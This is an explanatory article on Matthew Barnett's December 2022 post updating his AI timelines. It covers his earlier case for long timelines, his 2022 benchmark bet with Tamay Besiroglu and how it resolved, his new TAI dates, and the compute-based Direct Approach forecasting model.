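# Matthew Barnett's December 2022 post "Updating my AI timelines"

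## Barnett's long timelines and the bet of April 2022

On 5 December 2022 the forecaster Matthew Barnett published a short post, "Updating my AI timelines", on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the risks of advanced AI. Barnett has worked as a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends. Until then, Barnett had argued that powerful AI was a long way off and had offered to bet money against anyone who disagreed. In the post, Barnett gave a new median date for transformative AI of 2047, more than two decades earlier than before.

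### The terms of the debate

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect, usually given as a probability distribution over years. People who disagree about timelines are often forecasting different events. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses the term for the time left until AI has truly transformative effects on the world, while others mean the time until a machine passes hard exams. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world on a very large scale. Barnett's December 2022 post dates it to the first year in which gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of all countries, grows by more than 30%, or to an event of comparable significance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as people across most mental work, though definitions vary. AGI may arrive well before TAI, since a capable system still has to spread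 through the economy.

The median of a timeline is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening, and the mode is the single most likely year. If the forecaster can think of many things that might delay the event by decades, such as war or regulation, the distribution has a long right tail and the median is later than the mode.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that developers use to train a model. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, a much-discussed forecast of the period, estimated the compute needed to train TAI and gave non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* explains that turning this range into dates also requires forecasting how quickly computing prices will fall,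 how quickly algorithms will become more efficient, and how much large actors will spend. Barnett first argued for long timelines largely by objecting to what forecasts of this kind leave out.

### Three reasons to expect a long wait

Barnett made that case in a 2021 post, "Three reasons to expect long AI timelines". One reason was deployment lag, since most technologies have taken decades to get from a first working version to a wide effect on the world. A forecast of TAI has to include that lag because it predicts when AI will have that wide effect.

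Another was that people overrate how general AI systems are. Many AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s expected that getting computers to master chess would let them master other tasks too, but it did not. Barnett suspected that people were making a similar mistake about language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. He granted that larger training runs would keep producing more general and more capable models, some of them good at things nobody had expected, but he could not see how a descendant of GPT-3 would come to manage a corporation.

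Barnett's remaining reason was regulation. He blamed burdensome rules for most of the high cost of nuclear energy and expected governments to slow AI down in the same way. He thought these effects would add a few decades even under some of the more optimistic assumptions in Cotra's report, and he found it "a bit difficult to see" how TAI would come within 50 years.

The main objection was that the arguments justify some delay, but not 50 years. One reader pointed out that they apply just as well to 3D printing, self-driving cars or virtual-reality headsets, though nobody would give 50 years for those, and that someone who had made the same arguments 40 years earlier would now be predicting TAI within ten years. This reader would have added perhaps five years to an existing forecast. Another, who accepted the points about deployment and regulation, also added about five years to Cotra's dates.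 Barnett replied that he had assumed, without saying so in the post, that current forecasts were ignoring these considerations, and that he had presented evidence for one side rather than fully weighing both. His reply is a fair defence of the three arguments, but it doesn't justify the figure of 50 years.

Readers also challenged individual arguments. One disputed the argument about deployment lag by comparing a true AGI to a highly skilled immigrant, who needs weeks rather than decades to find work and could found companies without waiting for anyone to adopt a new technology. A chart showing that adoption had sped up over time surprised Barnett, who updated in response. A calculation in the same discussion supported Barnett's side. Americans teleworked an average of 5.8 days a month in 2020, and if AI took over all of those days within one year, productivity would rise by about 29%, just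 short of the 30% growth that Barnett later chose as the threshold for TAI.

Critics of the argument about regulation said that AI development consists mostly of writing and testing code inside research departments, which governments would find hard to police, and that a country that held back would lose out to its rivals. If Barnett was right about the costs of nuclear power, the nuclear example weakens the point about rivals, because cheap reactors would have rewarded any country that loosened its rules, and none did. But readers also disputed his claim about those costs.

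The generality argument held up worst. One critic objected that the same reasoning, applied to evolution, would imply that human beings cannot manage corporations, since nothing in the ancestral environment trained them for it. The critic added that Cotra's framework was an attempt to estimate how much scaling might be enough. Barnett first replied that one could have said the same to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had Shannon claimed that enough brute-force search would solve translation. About two years later, Barnett returned to the exchange and conceded much of the point. Barnett now thought that AI might do something very similar to a chief executive's job within perhaps five years, and that the section on generality needed a complete rewrite. Barnett still held that large firms would not give an AI such a job until it had built up a long record of reliability, much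 as regulators doubted Tesla's autopilot although it seemed to do the right thing in perhaps 99% of situations. Barnett also still considered the regulation argument underrated.

### The offer and its odds

In April 2022 a pseudonymous LessWrong user, shaken by a single week's research papers, posted that there was a more than 30% chance that the world had already entered the "crunch-time" of a short timeline, with three to seven years left before AI systems became extremely dangerous. The user wanted the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, to pull the "fire alarm". Barnett and a fellow forecaster, Tamay Besiroglu, thought the claim was strongly overstated and worried that it would push those leaders to act hastily. They responded on 9 April with a post of their own. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022)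 offered to bet up to $1,000 on the disagreement. The next day the user retracted the call for an alarm as rash but stood by the probability.

The offer listed seven milestones, and Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of them occurred by the deadline. They gave odds of 1:1 for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and asked for 3:1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030. Two readers accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 version, with $500 on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, putting up $1,500 against their $500.

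Those odds limit what can be inferred from the bet. Someone who risks $500 to win $1,500 breaks even by winning a quarter of the time, so Barnett and Besiroglu could have thought it 70% likely that two milestones would be reached by 2030 and still have liked the bet. Barnett in fact put his chance of losing the 2030 version above 50%. Readers immediately objected that such terms did not contradict the fire-alarm post, which had claimed only about a 30% chance of something much stronger. One argued that anyone offering even money against an olympiad gold medal, a billion-dollar training run and expert exam scores, all within four years, already held a short timeline.

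Barnett rejected the inference. Unlike some forecasters, he did not expect a fast takeoff, in which a modest "seed" AI rewrites its own code until it far surpasses people. He thought AI would have to automate a wide range of labour before it transformed anything. AI had been doing well on benchmarks since 2012, and each time researchers had invented a harder one. Barnett and Besiroglu chose benchmarks because both camps expected high scores to come before AGI, which made the scores a neutral measure. The defence is coherent, but if a believer in late TAI can expect to lose the bet, the bet is a poor argument against early TAI.

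Bets on catastrophe also have a well-known problem: a person who expects disaster by 2030 has little use for winnings in 2030. Helm-Burger stood to earn 33% on money at risk for almost eight years, which one reader thought was worse than an index fund. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered a chain of two-year contracts to partly address this. Helm-Burger did not mind, and said the purpose was to show that the belief was serious.

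In June 2022, within three months of the bet, Google announced that its language model Minerva had scored above 50% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for high-school students. The best earlier score was 6.9%. Barnett then put the chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These are the break-even points at 1:1 and 3:1, so by Barnett's own estimate both bets now had an expected value of zero. Yet Barnett's median date for AGI moved by only a few years. Barnett had previously relied on what others had written about the problems, but after downloading them found that many were routine exercises, some of which the calculating website Wolfram Alpha could solve. The old record also belonged to a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. Barnett concluded that MATH was easy, not that language models were good at mathematics. One of the people betting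 against Barnett replied that this was still a reason for shorter timelines, since it meant that existing models had been able to do more than anyone had noticed. The same person proposed a second bet with a replacement for MATH, which Barnett declined.

### The seven milestones

By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose the bet, and wrote a retrospective that reviewed the milestones one by one. Barnett called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with medium or long timelines, and was surprised that so few people had wanted to take it. The table lists Barnett's criticisms alongside the outcomes, judged by the bet's written rules.

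| Milestone and rule | What Barnett said was wrong with it | Met by 1 January 2026? | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark with 57 subjects | Guessing alone scores 25%; the trend pointed past 90% within a few years | Not shown: the average passed, but the rule covers each task | Not shown |
| A single training run that used over 10^30 FLOP, or hardware worth $1bn at cloud prices | Compute was doubling every six months; 3.5 more years of that would easily lose it | No settled estimate | No settled estimate |
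| Above 90% on MATH, without calculators or code | About 80% of the problems need no real insight | Yes, on reported scores | Yes |
| Above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, counting one attempt and requiring every test to pass | Incorrect programs could pass all the tests | Not shown | Not shown |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), on questions absent from the training data | Gold is probably easier than Barnett had believed | Yes, July 2025 | Yes |
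| A robot that washes and puts away dishes in under 120% of human time, with errors in under 1% of tests | Nothing: Barnett still thought the prediction right | No | No qualifying report known |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software, on Tesla's own figures | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime; Barnett had meant a human-level bar | No | No qualifying figures known |

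The olympiad result is the clearest. The bet borrowed its criteria from a wager between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, described in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano later spelled out the conditions on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold. The system had to exist before the contest, finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and earn its medal from complete solutions, with no partial credit. A company also could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. In July 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model had solved five of that year's six problems perfectly, scoring 35 points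 out of 42. The olympiad's coordinators graded the answers by the standard they apply to students. The market resolved to yes, according to a comment under Christiano's post, and Christiano confirmed the result.

AI had passed the bet's MATH threshold earlier. In May 2024 Google reported a score above 90% for a version of Gemini specialised in mathematics. The bet excluded systems that had trained on test questions, and a 2024 paper found that models did worse on MATH problems once researchers changed the numbers. Some readers of Barnett and Besiroglu's post took this as strong evidence that MATH had leaked into training data. The inference is weak, because contest writers pick numbers that work out neatly, so new numbers make a problem harder for people too. According to one reply, the paper had no human scores to compare with. On a similar check of a simpler mathematics benchmark, the leading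 American models showed very little sign of having memorised the answers.

The doubt about MMLU and APPS is whether the required scores have been published, not whether current models could achieve them. A high MMLU average can include a low score in one subject, and the APPS milestone needs someone to publish a particular kind of score on an ageing test. Barnett anticipated this in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, writing that the pair would very probably lose unless something weird happened, such as researchers no longer publishing on the chosen benchmarks. The compute milestone also depends on estimates, because the rule counts the cost of a single training run, and owning a billion-dollar data centre is not enough.

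The physical milestones, by contrast, were still unmet when the 2026 deadline passed. Barnett had correctly remained confident that the one about dishes would not be met in time, but the retrospective overcorrected on self-driving. Barnett wrote that the technology was already quite good and could not reconstruct the reason for having bet against it. However, the rule for that milestone counts every mistake that requires a human to step in, in all weather and on all kinds of road.

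On a strict reading, Barnett and Besiroglu lost the 2026 bet by the smallest possible margin, because of the MATH and olympiad results. The olympiad result came less than six months before the deadline. The same two results also decide the 2030 bet.

### Two early concessions

Neither bettor waited for this before conceding. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with an average of 86.4% on MMLU, and readers began to say the bet was over. Barnett pointed out that an average did not show the score on each task, and he doubted that OpenAI would spend a billion dollars on training one model very soon. None of the seven milestones had clearly been met, but he thought a win would now probably rest on a technicality, and he did not want years of people declaring victory early. He conceded on 16 March 2023 without asking Besiroglu to do the same. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and both paid.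 One of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research, and asked for the option to reverse the payment if things went unexpectedly well for the world.

A reader asked whether Barnett should now accept the claim that dangerous AI was three to seven years away, if the bet was a test of that claim and Barnett had lost it with almost three years to spare. Barnett disagreed. Barnett's median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over the previous two years, while the median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. Excellent software could still take a long time to change how people live, because of regulation or a setback such as a war.

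The loss shows that Barnett misjudged how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, and by Barnett's own account much of the error came from not looking closely at the tests. It is also some evidence about economic transformation, though how much is a matter of judgement. Christiano had written in advance that an olympiad gold would raise the probability of TAI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That is a large increase for one milestone, but it still leaves TAI by then less likely than not.

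A bet on the economy can be settled by economic growth itself, without using exam scores or medals. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win $240,000 if real output per person in the United States grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, and lose $60,000 if it does not. At those odds, they break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

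## The December 2022 post: six reasons and new dates

Barnett published *Updating my AI timelines* on 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the post discusses. In a note dated 11/4/2022 at the top of their bet offer, Barnett and Besiroglu recorded that Barnett now expected to lose. The note links to the post, although its date is earlier than the post's. Perhaps Barnett wrote the note in November, when he reviewed the bet, and added the link later.

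Barnett had not meant to become known as "a long AI timelines guy", but felt that people had come to see him as one. The post is about a page long and lists six reasons for updating his timelines. Barnett called the list incomplete and explained several of the reasons further in the comments.

### The six reasons

Barnett had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which every step takes a real inference and one misunderstanding can make the whole answer incoherent. For illustration, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from an error will complete a 50-step argument only about 8% of the time. A small improvement, to 99% per step, raises that to about 61%. After using ChatGPT and other models, Barnett concluded that long reasoning was about as hard for them as summarising a document or following a plot, where he already thought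 they were making good progress. He added that he should perhaps have trusted one of his own forecasts, which put human-level language models at 2030.

Barnett attributed his update from ChatGPT to his own "prior state of ignorance", since he did not think the model had major new abilities. He had tried three versions of GPT-3, the newest only days before ChatGPT came out, but had never been good at finding the right prompt. When he asked for dialogue, the replies were often incoherent or superficial. ChatGPT showed him how much a good prompt or some fine-tuning could improve such a model's output, and he called this a stronger update than almost any other he had made from a language model.

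One reader disagreed because an older GPT-3 model had given nonsense answers to causal puzzles about half the time, while ChatGPT handled them well. In one puzzle, two people throw rocks at the same window, and the model must say whether the window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Another reader later ran two of the puzzles on several models. The older model solved the rock puzzle, then failed it when the reader added "Let us think" to the prompt. Two attempts per puzzle is thin evidence, but the result fits Barnett's view that users could easily misjudge these models because of how they phrased a question.

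Learning that existing models were better than he had thought was mainly a reason for Barnett to move the starting point of his forecast forward once, whereas a sudden leap in ability would have suggested that AI was improving faster than he had believed. People who had already rated the models highly had less to correct. One reader with a median between 2032 and 2042 became more worried about the danger after seeing ChatGPT, but kept the same dates. Another still saw long-term coherent behaviour as a possible hard barrier, and pointed out that no GPT model could yet order a USB stick online.

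Barnett had also built his own forecasting model, which gave a median of 2037 for TAI. He did not have much confidence in the model or its parameters, but he trusted it more than his intuition, which had favoured much later dates. He published the method two months later in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, where he wrote that the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting TAI, and that existing models were probably even worse.

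The post has only one sentence on the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, with no estimate of the size of the effect. Ajeya Cotra had discussed the idea in more detail that summer, while revising her own timeline. In her simplified example, the field needs ten more years of human work to build an AI that can do science. If AI developers first make the field ten times as productive, that work takes one year. A reader objected that this treats human labour as the bottleneck, when much of the research that advances the field is limited by computing power, which would not increase if AI replaced the humans. Barnett did not say where he stood on this. He had rejected a fast takeoff in April, but a partial speed-up of research is a much weaker claim and is consistent with that view.

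Barnett also thought he had underestimated the returns to scaling, meaning how much models improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data. He thought he had also underestimated the chance that large companies would quickly raise their training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion. He was still unsure that this would happen within ten years, but his view had changed a lot from eight months earlier, when he listed a $1 billion training run among the milestones he was betting against.

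Almost everyone else seemed to be moving to shorter timelines too. The exceptions Barnett named were people who already expected TAI in 5 to 15 years and a few holdouts such as the economist Robin Hanson. Cotra is the clearest example. In August, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) drew attention to her new median. She now gave TAI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reader wanted the 15% figure in the headline so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040.

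Barnett wrote that a substantial update was appropriate even after adjusting for the bandwagon effect, but did not say how large his adjustment was. It should probably have been considerable, because much of Cotra's revision was not independent evidence. One of her main reasons was the effect of AI on AI research, which Barnett had already counted separately. Another was that AI had beaten forecasts on benchmarks, mostly MATH and MMLU, both of which were in Barnett's own bet. Cotra had also lowered her threshold for TAI from a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can to one that could automate most machine-learning research and engineering. Some of her ten-year shift therefore came from a change in what she was forecasting.

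Cotra's figures also depend on how long spending can keep rising. They imply that the chance of TAI arriving in a given year is 3.75% between 2036 and 2040 and 1% in the decade after. Readers found the drop too steep. Cotra defended its general shape. She argued that training budgets were growing quickly from a low base, and that if TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars and would struggle to keep increasing it. She accepted that the exact numbers might shift if she thought about them more.

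Barnett's last reason was regulation. He still thought other forecasters underrated it, but he had become less confident about how long it would delay AI, and cut his expected delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. If the delay were a fixed number of years, it would move a median of 2037 to 2057 under the old assumption, and to between 2040 and 2047 under the new one.

Barnett did not explain the new range. One participant in the discussion of Cotra's revision made the case for a long delay on the grounds that advanced AI needs chips from factories that cost billions of dollars and are easy for governments to find and control. Governments had also shown in 2020 that they could impose sweeping rules quickly, when they confined over half of the world's population to their homes. But another participant expected the public to keep playing down each advance in AI until it was too late to regulate.

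Three weeks after the update, Barnett returned to regulation in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. Digital artists were protesting against AI-generated images, and some people worried about AI risk wanted to support them in order to slow AI down. Barnett was sympathetic to delaying AI for safety but warned against supporting just any rule that might do so. He argued that AI development depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that a rule blocking one of them leaves the others free to advance. A strict copyright law might also deprive researchers of data that would help make AI safe, and could be hard to replace with a better one. A critic replied that almost any rule that makes risky AI harder or less profitable to develop will slow it down. Barnett's argument implies that a good deal of regulation could pass without delaying TAI much.

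### What would count as transformative

Barnett's threshold for TAI is growth in world output of 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles in about 2.6 years and grows almost fourteenfold in ten years. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Barnett measured growth from a prior peak, which excludes recoveries from slumps. If world output fell by a quarter and fully recovered the next year, it would grow 33% from the low point but only return to its earlier level.

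Barnett called this "a very high bar". World output has never grown that fast. He recalled that a few fast-growing countries had reached about 14% in a year, but none of them was at the technological frontier. By this standard the internet boom of the 1990s "barely mattered", and he could easily imagine AI having an effect of that size within ten years without meeting the definition. He wrote that meeting it would take something that radically changed how people live or made them extinct. A catastrophe caused by AI would therefore count as TAI arriving, and an unrelated one would count as a delay.

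The 30% growth threshold also explains how Barnett could call AI dangerous and still give a date as late as 2047. He thought AI could probably become highly competent, general and dangerous well before it could push growth above that threshold, so his timeline for AGI might be "quite a lot shorter", depending on the definition.

### The dates and their conditions

Barnett gave several dates, some in the post and some in the comments, and each depends on what it assumes.

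| Forecast | Date | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional median | About 2047 | Nothing: it allows for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong |
| Unconditional mode | About 2035 | Nothing |
| A weak bet on TAI | Before 2039 | No such delay or catastrophe, and no fundamental error |
| Inside-view median | About 2037 | No delays |
| Inside-view mode | 2029 | No delays |

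An inside view is a forecast that takes one's own model of the subject at face value. The 2037 and 2039 dates are roughly consistent, since someone who would weakly bet on TAI before 2039 thinks it slightly more likely than not by then. Barnett's unconditional median is ten years later than his inside-view median to allow for everything that could interfere.

How much that allowance moves the median depends on how much probability it takes up, and Barnett put a number on only one part, the 15%. The following calculation is an illustration and does not reproduce his method. Suppose that a share *q* of the total probability lies in worlds where TAI comes after 2047 or never. For the overall chance by 2047 to be 50%, the chance in the remaining worlds, *p*, has to satisfy

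(1 − *q*) × *p* = 0.5, so *p* = 0.5 / (1 − *q*).

If being fundamentally wrong always meant a date after 2047 and nothing else interfered, *q* would be 15% and *p* would be 59%. If wars, regulation and other setbacks bring *q* up to 30%, *p* rises to 71%. A forecaster can therefore give 2047 as the median while thinking that TAI is quite likely to arrive before then if nothing goes wrong. Barnett's median is later than Cotra's 2040, but this does not show that he expected slower technical progress, because the difference may come largely from these allowances and from his demanding definition.

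### Objections in the comments

One reader disagreed with how Barnett had treated regulation. Rules that stop companies from replacing workers would delay the growth he was forecasting, but an AI in a laboratory could still become dangerous while most of the economy ran on human labour. Barnett's own distinction between dangerous AI and 30% growth allows for this, so his 2047 date should not reassure anyone worried mainly about the danger.

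The thread also discussed how much rules on chips could delay both. One participant argued that even a worldwide 100% tax on AI chips would delay AGI by only months. The tax would halve what a given budget buys, but the participant said effective compute, which combines better hardware with better algorithms, was doubling more than once a year. Developers would therefore make up the loss within one doubling and then continue as before. A tax in only some countries would cause even less delay, since chip designers could sell in the others. Another participant saw more than a 10% chance of much harsher controls that would cut the largest developers' effective compute by over 99%. A hundredfold cut would take between six and seven doublings to make up. At one doubling a year, the delay would be more than six years, within Barnett's range of 3 to 10, though it would be longer if the controls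 also slowed the growth of computing power.

Another reader asked why Barnett was forecasting growth when people cared about the risk instead. Barnett agreed that the timing of the risk was probably more important. But if AI improved gradually, he said, people might lose control of their institutions bit by bit, and nobody could name the date on which it happened. He wrote that growth was "the easy way out of this problem" and not ideal. Others can check a growth forecast, but someone deciding how urgently to work on AI safety needs a date for the risk, which Barnett did not supply.

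A third reader found the dates odd. With 2023 about to begin, the mode was 12 years away and the median 24, and the reader would have guessed that explosive growth was more likely to begin in 2040 than in 2035. Barnett agreed that the mode appeared much too near. He replied that the model had produced a highly skewed distribution, to which he had added several years for delays, catastrophes and the chance that the model was totally wrong. He encouraged the reader to build a model and see how far apart the mode and median could be.

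A standard skewed curve supports Barnett here. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the waiting time for TAI is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A mode of 12 years and a median of 24 fit such a curve, which leaves a 10% chance that TAI takes about 70 years or more. The chance of TAI arriving in 2035 is then about 2.8%, and in 2040 about 2.6%. The curve is so flat near its peak that it hardly matters which year is the mode, and "a mode around 2035" is not a prediction that TAI will arrive in 2035.

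Other readers thought the whole forecast was still too late. One predicted that within a year Barnett would bring his median forward by at least another five years. Barnett thought that possible, but said he was already trying to allow for GPT-4, which he expected to be very impressive. He explained that his median was so late mainly because of the possible delays and the high bar.

### What remained of the earlier scepticism

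Deployment lag held up best of the three arguments Barnett had made in 2021. A reader recommended the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's research on why people can see the potential of a new technology decades before it affects the economy. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and according to the reader, information technology drove rapid growth in the United States in the next decade. Barnett replied that he had cited this line of research in his 2021 post, and that it helped explain why his median was still as late as 2047 after what he considered a strong update.

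Barnett also still expected regulation to delay AI, but by less than before. When a reader pointed out that strict nuclear regulation came only after the bomb, the reply in the thread was that AI would do visible harm before it was fully developed, which would give governments an earlier reason to act. On generality, Barnett no longer thought that sustained reasoning was a special obstacle for language models, and he was less sure that companies would stop short of spending enough to find out how far scaling could go.

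In March 2023 Barnett said his fundamental model had not changed, although current technology impressed him much more than before. Even with a median of 2047, he saw a good chance that there would be no major delays and that AI would radically transform the human condition in the 2030s.

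## The language-model forecasts behind the new dates

The December 2022 post relies on two of Barnett's models, an extrapolation from 2021 and the model behind the 2037 median. Both start from how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, but don't forecast economic growth. Barnett assumed that TAI would follow once AI could reason well, and later called that assumption questionable.

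### The 2021 extrapolation

Claude Shannon measured the unpredictability of a text by its entropy, the average surprise per symbol. A symbol with probability *p* carries a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits, so the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because the next flip is rarely a surprise. English is also partly predictable, since a "q" nearly always comes before a "u". In the early 1950s Shannon estimated its entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, partly by asking people to guess the next letter of a text.

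Cross-entropy measures how poorly a language model predicts real text on average, and it cannot fall below the entropy of the text itself. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely words. GPT-3 scored 20.5 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. At Barnett's figure of 5.6 characters per word, that is about 0.78 bits per character, already close to Shannon's lower estimate.

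Barnett collected the record scores on eight text-prediction benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each, and noted when each line would reach 0.6 bits per character. The dates ran from November 2021 to November 2034. Their mean was 23 December 2024, but five of the eight lines reached 0.6 before the end of 2022, and two benchmarks with late dates pulled the mean up. Barnett also fitted lines to the standing record sampled every 14 days. This moved one benchmark's date by three years, changed the latest date to April 2035, and shifted the mean to about the start of 2026. Any threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 bits changed the result by a few years at most.

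Barnett concluded that a human-level language model would arrive in the mid-2020s if the trends held, but wrote that the calculation did not represent his inside view. The scores came from user submissions to a website, and Shannon's estimate was 70 years old and based on different texts. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett recalled the result less precisely, as "by 2030".

The larger problem was that Barnett had treated the entropy of English as roughly human level, although he noted even then that a model that reached it would be superhuman at prediction. That entropy is a floor on prediction error, but a straight-line extrapolation reaches it on a definite date and then falls below it, which no real model's error can do. If error instead follows a curve that flattens out above the floor, no finite amount of computing reaches it. Barnett's second model is meant to estimate how close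 to the floor a language model has to get.

### From prediction error to human-like text

Barnett called the new method the Direct Approach and published it on 10 February 2023 in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. The mathematics is in a longer report by Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. It begins with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one to more than 400 models:

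L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. L is the loss, measured as cross-entropy per token in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, and that most large models of the time were trained on far too little text. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same computing budget as the earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

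Barnett and Besiroglu take E to be the entropy of human text. Cross-entropy equals entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the rest of the cross-entropy is the divergence between human text and the model's text. This divergence determines how quickly a judge can tell the two apart.

An ideal judge would know exactly how likely a human and the model each are to write any given token. The judge starts at even odds and updates after every token, which on average moves the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by the remainder. A judge who wants 90% confidence stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction and is right nine times in ten, so the average total movement towards the truth is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. The expected number of tokens is therefore 1.76 divided by the remainder.

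Human judges miss much of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor, which multiplies the number of tokens a person needs. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These give:

- size term: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
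- remainder: about 0.247 nats per token
- ideal judge: 1.76 / 0.247 ≈ 7 tokens
- human judge with a slowdown factor of 50: about 356 tokens, or some 270 words

By this reckoning, an expert would need a long paragraph of Chinchilla's writing to be 90% sure that a machine had produced it.

The method then relies on the principle that a model indistinguishable from an expert must be about as competent as one. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise that an opponent is a chess program, and most games end well before that, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. The converse is false, since a superhuman program may be easy to spot. The compute needed to imitate experts is therefore a soft upper bound on the compute needed to match them.

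For TAI, Barnett chose scientific research as the task and the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens on average, as the test. To pass for human over that length with a slowdown of 50, a model needs a remainder of about 0.016. Given the published constants and the best split between model size and data, this takes roughly 3 × 10^31 FLOP, about 50 million times Chinchilla's training compute. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Doubling the length of text multiplies the compute by about 90, and reducing the slowdown from 50 to 10 raises the requirement to about 10^36 FLOP.

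Barnett had no measurement of the slowdown. He suggested estimating how long a text Chinchilla could reason coherently over, then reading the slowdown off a chart. Someone who thought Chinchilla could manage a tweet but not a short blog post would put the slowdown factor between 10 and 50. Barnett concluded from such reasoning that TAI would probably take 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and that 10^40 FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound. He later centred his own distribution on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

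Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, estimated the slowdown from a public game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players guessed correctly 60–70% of the time after roughly 30 to 50 tokens, which implies a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like papers would then cost about 200 years of world output, and concluded that the first AGI would almost certainly be something else. The measurement is rough because the game used several bots, while Liu compared the results with the estimated compute of only GPT-4. Still, it is the only estimate here based on how people performed, and it implies a much higher bound than Barnett's.

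### From compute to dates

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later version of the forecast, converts a compute requirement into a date. It multiplies spending on the largest training run by the operations each dollar buys, and then by the gain from better algorithms. It dates TAI to the first year in which this "effective compute" exceeds the requirement. The date is therefore when someone could train such a system, and doesn't include the time the system would take to transform the economy.

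The model starts in 2023 with a $61 million training run and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which gives about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, six orders of magnitude short of the requirement worked out above. Epoch AI's baseline for algorithmic progress, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, comes from research on computer vision. At that rate, better algorithms alone would close the gap in about 15 years, and cheaper chips and larger budgets would close it sooner. The model limits spending to a share of GWP, most likely between about 0.01% and 1.5%.

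The program repeats the calculation many times, drawing its inputs from probability distributions. Epoch polled its own staff for the least certain inputs. Their middle 70% range for the slowdown ran from about 10 to 290. With the published constants, going from one end of that range to the other changes the required compute by a factor of more than a billion.

A reader noticed that the first published version of the model gave about a 12% chance that TAI had already arrived, and only about 11% that it would arrive between then and 2027. Barnett replied that he had chosen the inputs without checking whether they implied TAI in the past, and that he did not yet know the best way to account for the fact that it had not arrived. He did not think 12% was that bad for a model built this way. Barnett and Besiroglu later added a correction, which also lowers the probability that TAI requires only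 slightly more compute than the largest training run so far.

In the same comments, one reader replaced Barnett's slowdown with their own estimate of 25 to 75 and found that the notebook's median moved from about 2041 to about 2042. Barnett had been revising the notebook as he found better inputs, which may explain why the December post gave 2037, and the median moved further in later versions.

| Version | Median year for TAI |
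|---|---|
| Barnett's post, December 2022 | 2037 |
| Notebook of February 2023, as one reader reported it | About 2041 |
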